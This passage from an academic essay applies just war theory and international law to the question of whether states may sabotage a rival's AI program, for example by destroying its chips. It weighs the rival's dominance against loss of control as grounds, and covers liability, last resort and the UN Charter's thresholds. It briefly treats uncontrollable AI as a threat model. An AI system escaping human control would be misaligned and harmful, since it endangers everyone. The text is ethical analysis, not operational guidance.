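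Frowe also thinks that Brunstetter and Braun misread when the tests apply. They treated *jus ad bellum* as a judgment that a government makes once, before the fighting, whereas limited force needs constant reassessment. Frowe replies that theorists of every school apply the tests throughout a conflict. Frowe's notes add that James Pattison, whom Brunstetter and Braun cited for the one-off reading, told her that they had misunderstood him. If a war becomes disproportionate to its cause, it becomes unjust, however sound the original decision was. (The sums can be difficult. If a war has already killed 30,000 people and victory would cost another 5,000 lives, it isn't obvious whether the government should weigh 35,000 deaths against its goal or only 5,000.)

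Probability of escalation is the one wholly new test in jus ad vim. Frowe thinks proportionality already covers it, because the harms that a use of force may cause include those of a wider war. Suppose an act of sabotage will kill nobody directly but has a 2 percent chance of starting a war that would kill 100,000 people. The expected harm is 0.02 × 100,000, or 2,000 deaths, and the government needs a cause weighty enough to justify that. The sabotage passes the escalation test, because war is unlikely at 2 percent, so the proportionality test is stricter in this case. Brunstetter and Braun could answer that they also keep a proportionality test, which would count the 2,000 deaths, but then the escalation test adds little. The philosopher Shawn Kaplan has made the same objection in more detail, according to Christian Braun's *Limited Force and the Fight for the Just War Tradition* (2023).

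But the war would start only if the rival chose to retaliate, and philosophers usually give less weight to "mediated" harms, which reach their victims through somebody else's decision. David Rodin has argued that this discount should be smaller in a defensive war, because a government has a duty of care to its own citizens. Frowe thinks he is mistaken. A government could therefore accept the figure of 2,000 but disagree with its critics about how much weight to give it.

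Frowe's remaining argument is about drones, which Brunstetter and Braun had partly in mind. A missile that kills fewer bystanders does better on proportionality, but it is no more discriminating than a less precise missile aimed at the same man. This distinction matters for AI because advocates of sabotage tend to stress how precise it can be. Precision confines the damage to the chips, but it doesn't make a civilian company's chips a legitimate target.

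I find one gap in all this, and it concerns just cause.

Proportionality is a matter of degree, but many modern theorists treat just cause as a threshold that only aggression meets. On their view, a government that has suffered a lesser wrong lacks just cause, however much it scales down the force it uses.

### Brunstetter's rejoinder

In *Jus ad Vim*, Brunstetter (2016) traces the dispute to two worldviews. He places Frowe among the revisionists, analytic philosophers who hold that the same moral rules govern killing in war and in peace. On their view, soldiers, like everyone else, may kill only people who have made themselves liable to be killed. Traditionalists such as Walzer think that war changes the rules, so that soldiers on both sides may kill each other even though one side is in the wrong. Braun observes that people who reject a second set of rules for war will naturally see no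 need for a third set for limited force.

The two camps also disagree about what just war theory is for. Walzer has said that one camp thinks it is about war and the other thinks it is about moral philosophy. Brunstetter sides with Walzer and starts from how international society judges violence in practice. He finds one framework for police work in peacetime, another for soldiers in war, and a gray area between them where the moral rules are unclear. American drone strikes fall into this gray area, and Brunstetter found it deeply troubling that the US government defended them in the language of just war.

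Walzer illustrates the gray area with an American drone attack on suspected terrorists in Yemen in November 2002. He imagines the same attack in Afghanistan, where the United States was at war, and in Philadelphia. It would have been an ordinary act of war in Afghanistan, but the rules of law enforcement would have forbidden it in Philadelphia. Yemen was between the two because its government was too weak to enforce the law.

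Frowe replies sharply that she never mentioned revisionism and that her objections also hold on traditional principles. She accuses Brunstetter of answering none of them and of confusing law with morality. In her view, moral principles apply to cases like Yemen even if the law neglects them.

Frowe is right that the escalation objection doesn't depend on her revisionist views, since theorists who aren't revisionists also make it. Braun thinks other parts of her critique do depend on them. The Yemen example doesn't prove that a third set of principles is necessary. The three places differ in whether anyone could arrest the men, how many bystanders were near, and how dangerous it was to wait. Judgments of last resort and proportionality depend on all these facts, so they can differ from place to place.

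Brunstetter has a better case if the question is what helps officials decide. He explains in a note to the rejoinder that he went on to develop a last-resort standard for preventive drone strikes. It combines a state's right in war to kill members of a terrorist group with due process and tight limits on harm to bystanders, both taken from law enforcement. Such a standard could be useful even if it followed entirely from the ordinary tests, just as a hospital checklist is useful without adding to medical knowledge.

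### Coady's reluctance and Ford's hybrid

In *Morality and Political Violence*, Coady (2007) prefers the word "violence" to "force", which he thinks makes killing, maiming and destroying sound like moving things around. He complains that people call it "force" when states use it and "violence" when terrorists do. He counts war, terrorism, armed intervention and violent covert operations as political violence, and looks for a general framework to cover them.

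One of Coady's examples is the American missile attack on a factory in Sudan in August 1998. Two weeks earlier, Thibault recounts in *The Troublesome Ethics of Jus ad Vim*, al-Qaeda had killed 224 people at two American embassies in Africa. Washington suspected the factory of making chemical weapons. The attack was brief, and the United States was not at war with Sudan, so it looks like a clear case of limited force. But by some accounts the factory produced half of Sudan's medicine, including drugs for malaria and tuberculosis. If that is true, the harm to civilians continued long after the explosion. Coady argues that an attacker must meet the moral standards for war even if the attack is short and the victim cannot fight back.

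Coady accepts that a violent act has something in its favor if it would kill and destroy far less than another, but he does not relax the requirement of last resort. Ford reports that Coady wants all political violence to satisfy a "genuine reluctance constraint", which requires a government to look for realistic solutions that do less damage. A raid may pass this test more easily than an invasion, but the government must still look for alternatives, however small the raid.

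Some philosophers would merge last resort into proportionality. *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* recommends dropping last resort because insisting on it can leave more innocent people badly harmed than a violent policy would. *In defence of necessity* (2023) opposes a similar merger because it obscures the purpose of each test. Keeping the tests separate seems right for limited force. A raid that kills one guard to prevent a massacre is clearly proportionate, but still wrong if calling the local police would have prevented the massacre.

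Ford shares many of Coady's worries but draws a different conclusion. Treating every small attack as war could let soldiers do what war permits, such as killing without warning. Ford would rather keep the word "war" for widespread armed conflict between political communities, and write a stricter code for killing outside it that borrows from both just war theory and policing. The code covers only cases where a soldier whose state is not at war intentionally kills someone who is a culpable unjust threat. The targets must have little regard for human rights and a record of unjust killing, and the state must have good reason to expect them to kill unjustly again. Ford has in mind men like Osama bin Laden, who led neither a state nor a gang that the police could simply arrest. Individual soldiers would also answer for their own use of lethal force, and could choose not to shoot.

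Coady fears that jus ad vim will make serious violence easier, first for the United States and then for other powers that can get away with it. Ford answers that the new code would slow this trend, but only if it adds constraints as well as lowering the threshold for using force. A government could accept both Coady's view that small attacks need as strong a justification as war and Ford's view that they should not carry war's permission to kill.

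Ford (2022) adds that Frowe overlooks legitimate authority. On Ford's account, the right to fight depends on the responsibility that a political authority gives its military institutions, and proportionality cannot settle who has that responsibility. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that limited force needs new tests, because legitimate authority is already one of the six.

### Christian Braun's third way

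Christian Braun concludes that limited force is a useful category, as the traditionalists say, but that a separate framework for it is redundant, as Frowe says. He reaches this view by asking why Walzer needed jus ad vim. Walzer's theory of war relies on modern international law, which treats borders as inviolable and self-defense as the standard just cause. A state that wants to respond to a smaller wrong cannot meet that standard, so Walzer had to add a separate framework for such cases.

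Aquinas needed no separate ethics of limited force, because he thought of war as a way for rulers to enforce justice and applied the same tests to large and small uses of force. In the late sixteenth century, the jurist Alberico Gentili distinguished "imperfect" war, meaning warlike acts in peacetime, from "perfect" war, a complete break between the two sides. By the nineteenth century, lawyers recognized a category of measures short of war, which the legal historian Stephen Neff describes as that century's version of just wars.

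Braun's history explains much of the disagreement. Whether jus ad vim is redundant depends on the theory of war it supplements. Its looser test for limited force adds something if just cause is a fixed threshold, as it largely is for Walzer, but adds nothing if just cause, like proportionality, already scales with the amount of force used.

To judge particular cases, Braun revives casuistry, a method that priests once used in the confessional and that medical ethicists have taken up since the 1960s. The casuist starts with a disputed case, compares it with a paradigm case, and places other cases between the two to see which differences matter. Braun hopes the real cases will appeal to traditionalists and the fixed steps to revisionists, who prize rigor but often rely on far-fetched thought experiments. Because people have abused casuistry to excuse nearly anything, he adds virtue ethics,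 which concerns the character and motives of those who act. In a review of *Limited Force and the Fight for the Just War Tradition*, Rory Cox explains that Braun relies mainly on moral norms, tests them against historical cases, and uses virtue as a "backstop".

Cox, a medieval historian, doubts that virtue will restrain armies and finds some of Braun's conclusions far too permissive. Braun would allow limited strikes as retribution, including against states that host terrorist groups which carry out attacks. Cox objects that this would have justified British strikes on the Republic of Ireland during the Troubles. Braun advises against striking great powers, for fear of nuclear war, but is more willing to allow strikes on weak states because they are less able to retaliate. Cox thinks this resembles the old realist doctrine that the strong do as they wish. Frowe's approach has a similar problem.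 If retaliation counts as a harm, attacking a weak state does less expected harm and is easier to justify.

### A covert operation against chips

Suppose one state's agents secretly ruin 20,000 advanced chips that a rival's leading laboratory has stored for a new data center. Nobody is hurt, and the laboratory's next model arrives four months late. Assume the attacker has good reason to fear the program, leaving aside whether fear alone can be a just cause.

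On Frowe's approach, the attacker applies the ordinary tests. The direct harm is small, although destroyed property matters somewhat and the risk of retaliation may matter much more. The attacker must also weigh the benefit of a four-month delay. That delay could be very valuable if the two governments use it to finish negotiating an inspection agreement. If the laboratory catches up, the delay is worth almost nothing, and even a bloodless operation may be disproportionate.

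Coady would probably call the operation political violence, because he is concerned with destruction as well as killing. He would give the attacker credit for sparing lives and then ask whether it had seriously tried talks or other less damaging measures.

If Brunstetter and Megan Braun's tests extend to covert operations, this operation does well on civilian deaths and may pass on last resort and escalation. The difficult test is authority, because an attacker can hardly ask the Security Council to approve an operation it wants to keep secret.

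Ford's code covers only killing, so it doesn't apply here, but Ford's point about authority does. Intelligence officers would be more likely than soldiers to do this work, and if the right to use force belongs to military institutions, it isn't clear that intelligence officers have that right.

Christian Braun would look for comparable cases and find few, which is partly why he left cyber operations out of his book. Stuxnet, an obvious comparison, is a poor paradigm because people still disagree about whether it was justified. Braun would also examine the attacker's motives. A state that ruins a rival's chips while racing to build the same system looks more interested in winning than in peace. If the rival is a nuclear power, his caution about great powers would also weigh against the operation.

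These views often reach the same verdict. If the attacker never tried to negotiate and war is likely, Frowe, Coady and Brunstetter would all reject the operation. Frowe would cite the expected harm, Coady the attacker's lack of reluctance to use force, and Brunstetter the probability of escalation. Frowe could accept the operation if talks have failed, war is very unlikely and the delay would be useful, because it would then do more good than harm. In the same case, Coady could accept it because no gentler option was left, but Brunstetter could accept it only as an exception to the rule about the Security Council.

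The ordinary and separate tests give different answers if the agents foresee a one-in-ten chance that a fire will kill the night guard. Under the ordinary tests, a large enough benefit could outweigh that risk, but under Brunstetter and Megan Braun's stricter rule about civilian deaths, the attacker should call off the operation. The separate tests are therefore not redundant here, but the change they make needs a defense. Brunstetter and Braun's argument from the smaller wrong works for an embassy bombing, but it works poorly for superintelligence, where the attacker is using a small amount of force against what it believes is an enormous danger.

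The views diverge again when a government repeats the operation. Ford says that jus ad vim judges each incident independently, and a government that did so might approve the tenth act of sabotage as easily as the first. The historian Samuel Moyn has a related fear, that limited force will go on without end because it seems humane. Frowe insists that the tests apply throughout a conflict, which gives a government reason to consider the campaign as a whole. Ten operations that each carry an independent 2 percent risk of war carry a combined risk of about 18 percent.

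## Can an AI program that has harmed no one be a just cause for force?

The state that secretly ruined its rival's 20,000 chips did so because it feared what the rival's next model would make possible. Nobody had attacked it. The rival had hired engineers and bought hardware, as AI developers do. In the usual cases of limited force, someone has already blown up an embassy or bombed a village, or is about to. Brunstetter and Braun relax the test of just cause to cover wrongs smaller than an invasion, but this does not justify force against an AI program that has harmed no one, because its builders have not committed even a small wrong.

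In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes prevention from preemption, which is the use of force against an attack that is about to happen. Stopping an AI program is prevention, because an attack would not be imminent even if a laboratory were about to build superintelligence. Someone would still have to turn the system against other countries or lose control of it.

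Most just war theorists forbid preventive war, and McMahan considers it uncontroversial that international law also forbids it. Just cause is therefore the hardest test for an attack on an AI program. A government can make its sabotage more precise or try harder to negotiate, but neither gives it a just cause.

### What counts as a threat

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer rejects any attack that does not respond to something an adversary has deliberately done. But he allows a state to strike before an attack is imminent if it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning that the adversary plainly intends harm and is actively preparing to do it, and that waiting would greatly increase the risk.

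Walzer's example is the Six Day War of 1967. In the second half of May, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel attacked on June 5. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war, yet he defends the strike because letting Nasser keep what he had gained would have left Israel open to attack at any time.

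An advocate of sabotage could borrow that last point, since a state whose rival had sole control of superintelligence would also be open to attack at any time. But Walzer also relied on the facts that Nasser had announced his aim and that his troop movements served no more limited goal. AI developers mostly say they want to cure diseases and sell software, and their programs do serve those goals, whatever else they might be for. Walzer adds that politicians' boasts are not threats in themselves, and that neither is the buildup of an ordinary arms race, unless it breaks a limit the parties have agreed on, formally or tacitly. By that standard, a rival's new data center is just part of the race unless it breaks an agreed limit on AI development.

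The mere ability to build something dangerous is poor evidence of a threat. In 2003 the American official John Bolton said that Iraq's "coterie" of nuclear scientists helped justify invading it. In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (2005), the Oxford philosopher Henry Shue replies that at least half the world's governments probably employ such scientists.

In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban, a legal philosopher at Georgetown University, rejects a general right to wage preventive war. The simplest argument for such a right is that a state's security is worth defending and fighting now may be better than fighting later. He objects that this would let India and Pakistan attack each other (an example he takes from Henry Kissinger), and that either side in the Cold War could have used it to justify a first strike. Decisions about war would also depend on guesses about what another government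 will do years from now, which its own leaders may not know.

Luban makes an exception for rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to threaten others. Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s is his model. He thinks an attack by such a state can count as imminent because it is very likely, even if it is not close in time. But only the probable victim may strike first, and only to stop an armed attack that would violate its people's basic rights. A threat to prosperity isn't enough. If it were, Japan would have been justified in attacking Pearl Harbor to protect its access to raw materials.

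On this view, a state may not sabotage a rival's AI program to protect its own software industry from ruin. If it fears conquest, whether it may do so depends on whether the rival is a rogue state, and rivals seldom agree about that. According to *Preemption* (Byrne 2011), a review of an essay collection with the same title, Luban himself later suggested that one could reasonably suspect the United States of "veering toward rogue status".

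### Does the case against preventive war cover sabotage?

Much of this debate was about invading Iraq, and not all of the arguments carry over to a wrecked cooling system.

Walzer later exempted force short of war from his case against preventive attacks, but only when the target is a brutal regime that has already attacked or massacred people. Luban worries that allowing preventive attacks would make wars too frequent, a concern that is somewhat weaker if the attack kills nobody. His worry that such attacks rely on guesswork remains just as strong, because a government that overestimates a rival's program is equally mistaken whether it bombs the data center or hacks it.

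McMahan's main objection is that the victims have done nothing to lose their right not to be harmed. It applies fully to a raid that kills one innocent night guard, but much less to one that damages only machines. McMahan sees a very strong case for Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was in effect limited force. Iraq was still officially at war with Israel, and he quotes a Baghdad newspaper as saying that the reactor was meant to threaten the "Zionist enemy" and not Iran. Once the reactor was running, bombing it would have released radioactive material. He also says that the raid caused no casualties, because Israel chose a Sunday, when the French engineers were away. Other accounts report that it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, which weakens Osirak as an example for his argument.

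Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, would allow some preventive force if the states that use it are held accountable both before and after. Their definition covers any military action against a harm that is neither under way nor imminent, so it includes a single strike. Before acting, the states proposing force would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states and present their evidence to the UN Security Council. Afterwards, an impartial body would judge whether their claims were accurate and whether the force was proportionate. It could penalize the attackers or, if they were right, the states that opposed them. If the Council blocked the action, the proposers could take their case to a coalition of democratic states with its own review. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that attackers put assets in escrow beforehand, so that they can't refuse to pay.

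This procedure suits an open strike better than covert sabotage, which a state can hardly announce in advance. The review afterwards would also be harder for AI than for Iraq. Inspectors could search Iraq for banned weapons and report finding none, but a search of a ruined data center might not reveal whether the next model trained there would have been dangerous. If the target were Chinese, Beijing would probably see a coalition of democracies as its accuser. Neta Crawford, a political scientist and contributor to the *Preemption* collection, objects to preventive force even with the Security Council's approval, because she thinks it undermines the legal order it aims to protect.

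Shue and David Rodin edited that collection in 2007, and they disagree with each other. Byrne reports that Rodin denies that preventive war is self-defense and doubts anyone can estimate its long-term consequences well enough to justify it by its results. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Preventive War, What Is It Good For?*, does judge wars by their results, and defends a few exceptional preventive wars, though not the war in Iraq. Shue would permit an early attack only if it does no more than eliminate the danger, is urgent, rests on well-verified intelligence, and follows principles that other states could accept. The first condition comes close to requiring limited force. Yet Byrne complains that the book never addresses whether sabotage like Stuxnet, or the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, counts as military action.

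### Dominance by a rival

People may want to stop a rival's AI program because they fear it will succeed or because they fear it will go wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) covers both dangers. The two dangers need separate treatment, because a rival whose program gives it dominance still has to decide how to use that dominance.

They describe two degrees of dominance. A state might gain weapons that let it subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" by making its rivals' nuclear forces useless, perhaps by locating all their submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defense that stops any retaliation. They also expect superintelligence to speed up military research in general, so the decisive weapon could be one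 nobody has thought of yet.

Delaney explains how a small lead in AI could become a large one. Once AI does most AI research, each advance might speed up the next, and the leading state could turn its advantage into economic and then military power. But he also argues that the size of the gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first, and that a country that keeps stealing its rival's models may never fall far behind. He adds that nuclear weapons are hard to neutralize, because governments can cut their command systems off from outside networks and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite catastrophic retaliation.

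Stokes also doubts that AGI would bring dominance automatically. The CNAS report lists loss of control and domestic political effects among the ways AGI could shift the balance of power, so building AGI might weaken a country.

Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so both sides argue mostly from analogy and from trends in current systems. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States built superintelligence alone. That belief could explain an attack or make a threat of sabotage credible, but it could provide a just cause only if it were well founded.

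Even good evidence that a rival will become dominant doesn't show what it will do next. Delaney notes that a dominant state might still decide that disempowering a rival wasn't worth it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and neither the Soviet Union nor China ever used nuclear weapons in war. The United States also didn't use its nuclear monopoly, which lasted until 1949, to conquer the Soviet Union. These three cases prove little about superintelligence, but in each one an attacker who was sure the worst would happen would have been wrong.

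### Loss of control

If developers cannot control what they are building, they endanger everyone, including their own families, just by continuing to build it. This danger does not depend on hostile intent or a later decision to attack.

Suppose a man is making explosives in the kitchen of an apartment building. He wishes his neighbors no harm and would die in an explosion himself. The neighbors may still break in and take away his chemicals without waiting for him to form a plan against them.

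Several theories of prevention do not justify force against a merely reckless laboratory, because they were written with enemies in mind. Walzer's test requires an intent to injure, which such a laboratory lacks. Luban excludes dangers whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate acts. He worries that otherwise any state that willingly emitted large amounts of greenhouse gases would become a legitimate target.

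Luban's example is a fair warning about war, but invading a country over its power stations seems absurd partly because war is a crude and deadly way to cut emissions. If one state were about to run an experiment that might poison the whole atmosphere, and another could stop it by disabling a pump, the first state's good intentions would be a weak objection to doing so. Luban's argument for excluding accidents is therefore less persuasive when the force is limited and the possible accident is enormous.

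The loss-of-control argument for force is weakest on evidence. A plan to dominate other countries may leave traces in documents and orders, but whether a new kind of AI will escape control is a technical question on which informed people disagree, and the developers may sincerely believe theirs won't. They also have a strong reason to listen to warnings, since they would die too. A government bent on dominance won't stop because its rivals ask it to, but one that learned its own program would probably kill its citizens might well stop. A state that fears loss of control should therefore share its evidence before using force. If it hasn't, force is harder to justify as a last resort.

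### Who is liable?

Traditional just war theorists allow attacks only on people who are actively posing a threat, and in a case of prevention nobody is doing so yet. McMahan replaces this standard with moral responsibility for an unjust threat, and people can be responsible for such a threat before they attack anyone.

McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy with a rare combination of genes that makes him more than 99 percent likely to become a serial killer. It may be permissible to lock the boy away, but this would wrong him because he has done nothing, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could manage. McMahan contrasts the boy with a man who learns that an old enemy will soon be temporarily paralyzed and writes a detailed plan to murder him then. The man has made himself liable to defensive force, even though the attack is a week away.

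An earlier offense can also make someone liable if it contributes to the later danger and is evidence of it. McMahan thinks Iraq might have committed such an offense if it had still held forbidden weapons in 2003, in breach of the 1991 ceasefire terms. More controversially, he thinks a firm intention to kill can make someone liable even without a plan.

Government leaders resemble the man with the murder plan if they have drawn up plans to subjugate other countries with AI, but not if they merely want their country to be strong. If the danger is loss of control, however, leaders can be liable without any hostile plan if they knowingly impose a serious risk on everyone. They are more responsible the clearer the warnings they have ignored.

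Engineers' responsibility also differs between the two causes. McMahan points out that when a government secretly plans an aggressive war, most of its soldiers know nothing about it. Those who enlisted agreed to fight when ordered, which may give them a small share of the responsibility. An engineer who improves a general-purpose model has made no such promise, and is even less responsible if a politician later uses the model for conquest. But engineers who build a system that nobody can control are making the dangerous thing themselves, and many of them have heard the warnings. Even then, a bomb that killed them would also kill the cleaners, and perhaps a colleague in the next office who works full time on keeping the same system safe.

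Founders and large shareholders who push a reckless project forward share responsibility for it. A teacher whose pension fund owns some of the company's stock does not, nor does a hospital that keeps its records in the data center the project uses.

When the program is private, it is harder to decide whether the host government is liable. Luban faced a similar problem with states that sponsor terrorists, tolerate them, or merely fail to suppress them. He wanted to keep the right to preventive war as narrow as possible, and he noted that if tolerance or failure were enough to justify it, the United States could have justified conquering Russia over its black market in uranium. By the same reasoning, a government that funds a reckless laboratory is more liable than one that has been slow to regulate it.

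If the danger comes from a flaw that nobody could have foreseen, no one is liable, and the developers are in the boy's position. Force against them might still be permissible as a kind of quarantine, but it would wrong them, and the attacker would owe them compensation. A state can pay for ruined chips much more easily than it can make up for a death. Sinnott-Armstrong would require reparations whenever the intelligence behind a preventive war proved faulty, and the same rule would suit sabotage.

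The more harm an attacker plans to do, the more responsibility it has to prove on the target's part. McMahan thinks that the boy's society may perhaps confine him but may not kill him, even if killing him would protect his victims more surely. Similarly, a company might be responsible enough to lose its chips even if none of its engineers is responsible enough to be killed. Limited force can therefore have a just cause where war has none, if it harms only property and someone who controls that property bears real responsibility for the danger.

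### When there is no last moment

McMahan considers several reasons for requiring that an attack be imminent. An imminent attack is strong evidence of danger, it leaves no time to call the police, and the attacker has had nearly every opportunity to change his mind. These are matters of degree, and McMahan thinks a distant attack could in principle be more certain than a near one. *Striking First* (2003) similarly argues that preemption and prevention differ in the weight of the evidence rather than in moral principle. *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* proposes separating the two by how certain the wrong is rather than how soon it will come.

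No stage of an AI program is comparable to troops massing on a border. Delaney finds no definite point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to warrant an attack. The obvious candidate is the automation of AI research, but that happens gradually. A state can also add chips and enlarge its training runs in steps so small that none looks like the moment to intervene.

Some writers ask instead whether a state has reached its last chance to act. *Just Strike*, a thesis by a US Air Force major (Huntsman, 2018), makes a "last window of opportunity" one of three conditions for striking first. According to Cook's (2010) review of the collection *Preemption*, Shue accepts in that book that acting first may be the only option left against a threat that is both certain and massive.

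The last chance to bomb the Osirak reactor safely was before it started up, so the deadline had a physical cause and a rough date. For an AI program, the last chance to act might come before the developer moves its chips underground, or before copies of a model exist in too many places to destroy.

But a closing window is a change in the attacker's opportunities, not evidence of the target's intentions. If a company is about to move its chips underground to protect them from terrorists, a rival state may have its last chance to attack them even though the danger is the same as before. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the pursuit of a decisive breakthrough could tempt rivals to act before their window closes. Still, waiting can make a threat harder to avert. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of Germany, which Britain and France had better reason to see as a threat in 1939 than in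 1936, but could have stopped more easily in 1936. A last chance can therefore be a reason to act now on good evidence of a grave danger, but it cannot make up for poor evidence. It also works poorly as a test for sabotage that only delays a program, because an attacker that gains four months can claim another last chance when they run out.

Luban shows why a high probability is not enough either. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of attacking each year, and an attack counts as imminent once its probability reaches 80 percent. The chance of at least one attack within N years is 1 − 0.9^N, which passes 80 percent after a little more than fifteen years. Luban thinks calling this attack imminent would stretch the word far beyond its meaning. A yearly chance of only 10 percent suggests that the rival doesn't now intend to attack, and the high cumulative probability reflects only the possibility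 of an accident or a change of policy.

His answer works for dominance, which depends on what the rival decides. It works less well for loss of control, where people fear an accident. A laboratory that ran a 10 percent risk of killing everyone each year would be doing something intolerable in its first year, without any need to add up the risk over fifteen years. But it would be hard to show that the risk was anywhere near 10 percent.

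### If one state may, its rival may too

A rule that lets the United States sabotage a dangerous Chinese program also lets China sabotage a dangerous American one. Delaney notes that the logic of MAIM applies to any pair of rivals, and that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

McMahan raises the moral side of this problem in discussing Iraq. The Bush administration cited Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggression and its hostile rhetoric as grounds for war. Critics replied that all three charges also applied to the United States. Officials could answer that American threats were never unjust, but McMahan observes that most citizens of most countries believe the same of their own country's threats.

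Shue is more concerned with safety, and builds on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence. Where states generally do not use force first, each can safely wait. Each also knows that its rival can wait, which makes waiting safer still. If one state announces that it will attack threats before they mature, its rival gains a reason to strike first, which gives the announcing state a reason to strike even sooner. Each could end up attacking in self-defense because it expects the other to do the same.

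Shue makes an exception for an enemy determined to attack no matter what anyone does. Threatening such an enemy gives it no new reason to attack, although it may panic and do something worse. He had terrorists in mind, and in 2005 he knew of no government then in power that was so committed to attacking the United States. The governments competing over AI today watch and respond to one another, so his argument applies to them. Limited force raises the same problem, because what matters is who uses force first. A state that has lost one data center to sabotage has a reason to disable its rival's hackers before they destroy another.

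Supporters of MAIM can accept the symmetry, because their scheme depends on it. But the justification fails for a state that sabotages a rival to prevent dominance while continuing its own program, because the attack brings that state closer to dominance and so gives the victim the same just cause for hitting back. The victim will also suspect that the attacker wanted a monopoly from the start. The attacker could answer this objection only by pointing to a real difference between the two states, such as the rival's record of conquest, and neither state can judge that impartially.

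When all sides share a danger, reciprocity narrows the case for force but does not defeat it. A government that fears loss of control can propose that any state may disable any program above a certain level of danger, including the government's own programs. The American or Chinese government, for example, would give up the right to object if foreign agents ruined a laboratory in its country that crossed the line. Its citizens would gain protection from reckless developers at home as well as abroad. Such a rule would permit force against programs that are intolerable in anyone's hands, but not against a program merely because it belongs to a rival.

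The rule would need a clear line. Shue insists that a state threatening preventive force must specify its targets precisely, because anyone unsure of being safe has a reason to attack first. AI development has no natural line, but governments could draw one, for example by agreeing on a maximum size for training runs. A developer that secretly exceeded that limit would be breaking an agreement, and Walzer treats this as more than ordinary arms racing. If the breach contributed to the danger, it could also be the kind of earlier offense that makes someone liable on McMahan's account.

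Luban allows preventive force only to the probable victim, which normally keeps the number of permitted attackers small. But if an uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone, every government is a probable victim, and this restriction would exclude none of them. Nearly two hundred governments could each decide, on their own evidence, whose data center to attack, without the accountability that Buchanan and Keohane demand.

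## What does international law allow below the threshold of war?

In the nineteenth century, states could use considerable force against each other without going to war. In January 1850 the British navy blockaded Greek ports and seized Greek ships because Greece had not compensated David Pacifico, a British subject whose house in Athens a mob had ransacked. Britain and Greece stayed at peace. Lawyers called this a pacific blockade and grouped it with reprisals, rescue missions and punitive expeditions. Thibault quotes Stephen Neff describing such measures as "acts of war taking place during a state of peace."

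A reprisal was an otherwise illegal act that a state could excuse as a response to an earlier wrong. In October 1914, Portuguese soldiers at Naulilaa, a border post in Angola, killed a German official and two officers after a misunderstanding, and German troops then attacked several Portuguese forts. Portugal was still neutral in the First World War. In 1928, arbitrators ruled against Germany, holding that a reprisal must respond to a real breach of law, follow a failed demand for redress, and not be wildly out of proportion to the offense. These conditions are close to just cause, last resort and proportionality, so lawyers had a rough version of *jus ad vim* nearly eighty years before Walzer named it.

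The UN Charter banned the use of force in 1945, including force short of war, so a government could no longer escape the ban by calling a bombardment a reprisal. The General Assembly made this explicit in 1970, when it declared that states must refrain from reprisals involving force. Reprisals without force are still allowed, and the International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that codifies international law, calls them "countermeasures". Governments still launch strikes that look like reprisals, but they usually describe them as self-defense, as the United States did when it bombed Libya in 1986.

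### The Charter's two thresholds

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars members from "the threat or use of force" against any state's territory or independence. It covers only acts for which a state is responsible, so a lone vandal who burns down a data center breaks criminal law but not the Charter. Force is lawful if the state where it is used consents, the Security Council authorizes it, or it is self-defense under Article 51. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* applies these rules to the American strikes on Iran in 2026 and concludes that they were illegal because the Council had not authorized them and they were not self-defense.

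The UN Charter's ban on threats of force matters for MAIM because deterrence depends on threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. A government that threatens to bomb a rival's data center unless training stops has therefore probably broken the Charter, even if it never attacks.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Most governments and lawyers read "armed attack" more narrowly than "use of force", relying on the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had mined Nicaraguan ports, attacked oil installations and a naval base, and armed and trained the contras, rebels who wanted to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, where rebels had received weapons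 from Nicaragua.

The Court rejected this defense by twelve votes to three. It held that only the gravest uses of force, as judged by their "scale and effects", are armed attacks. Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack, but giving rebels weapons is not. Arming and training the contras was still an illegal use of force by the United States, though funding them was not. Under this judgment, a state can be the victim of illegal force and have no right to respond with force.

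Suppose Chinese agents burn out the transformers at an American data center and nobody is hurt. This is probably a use of force, but it may well be too small to count as an armed attack. On the International Court of Justice's view, the United States could then expel diplomats, impose sanctions or take countermeasures, but could not bomb anything in China. The American government has never accepted this view, and holds that any illegal use of force can trigger self-defense, provided the response is necessary and proportionate. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) surveys governments' official positions on cyber operations and finds no other state that has publicly taken the American position. That position is awkward for a country considering sabotage, because it would also let China respond with force if American agents burned out transformers there.

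The gap helps keep small incidents from escalating, but it also rewards an attacker who stays just below the threshold of an armed attack. Gill and Ducheine (2013), in *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, offer a partial remedy. They define an armed attack as more than a small, isolated incident, but would count a series of small attacks as one armed attack if the same attacker carried them out against the same state and they were reasonably close in time and place. A state that damages a rival's chips every few months could therefore give that rival a right of self-defense, even though no single operation would.

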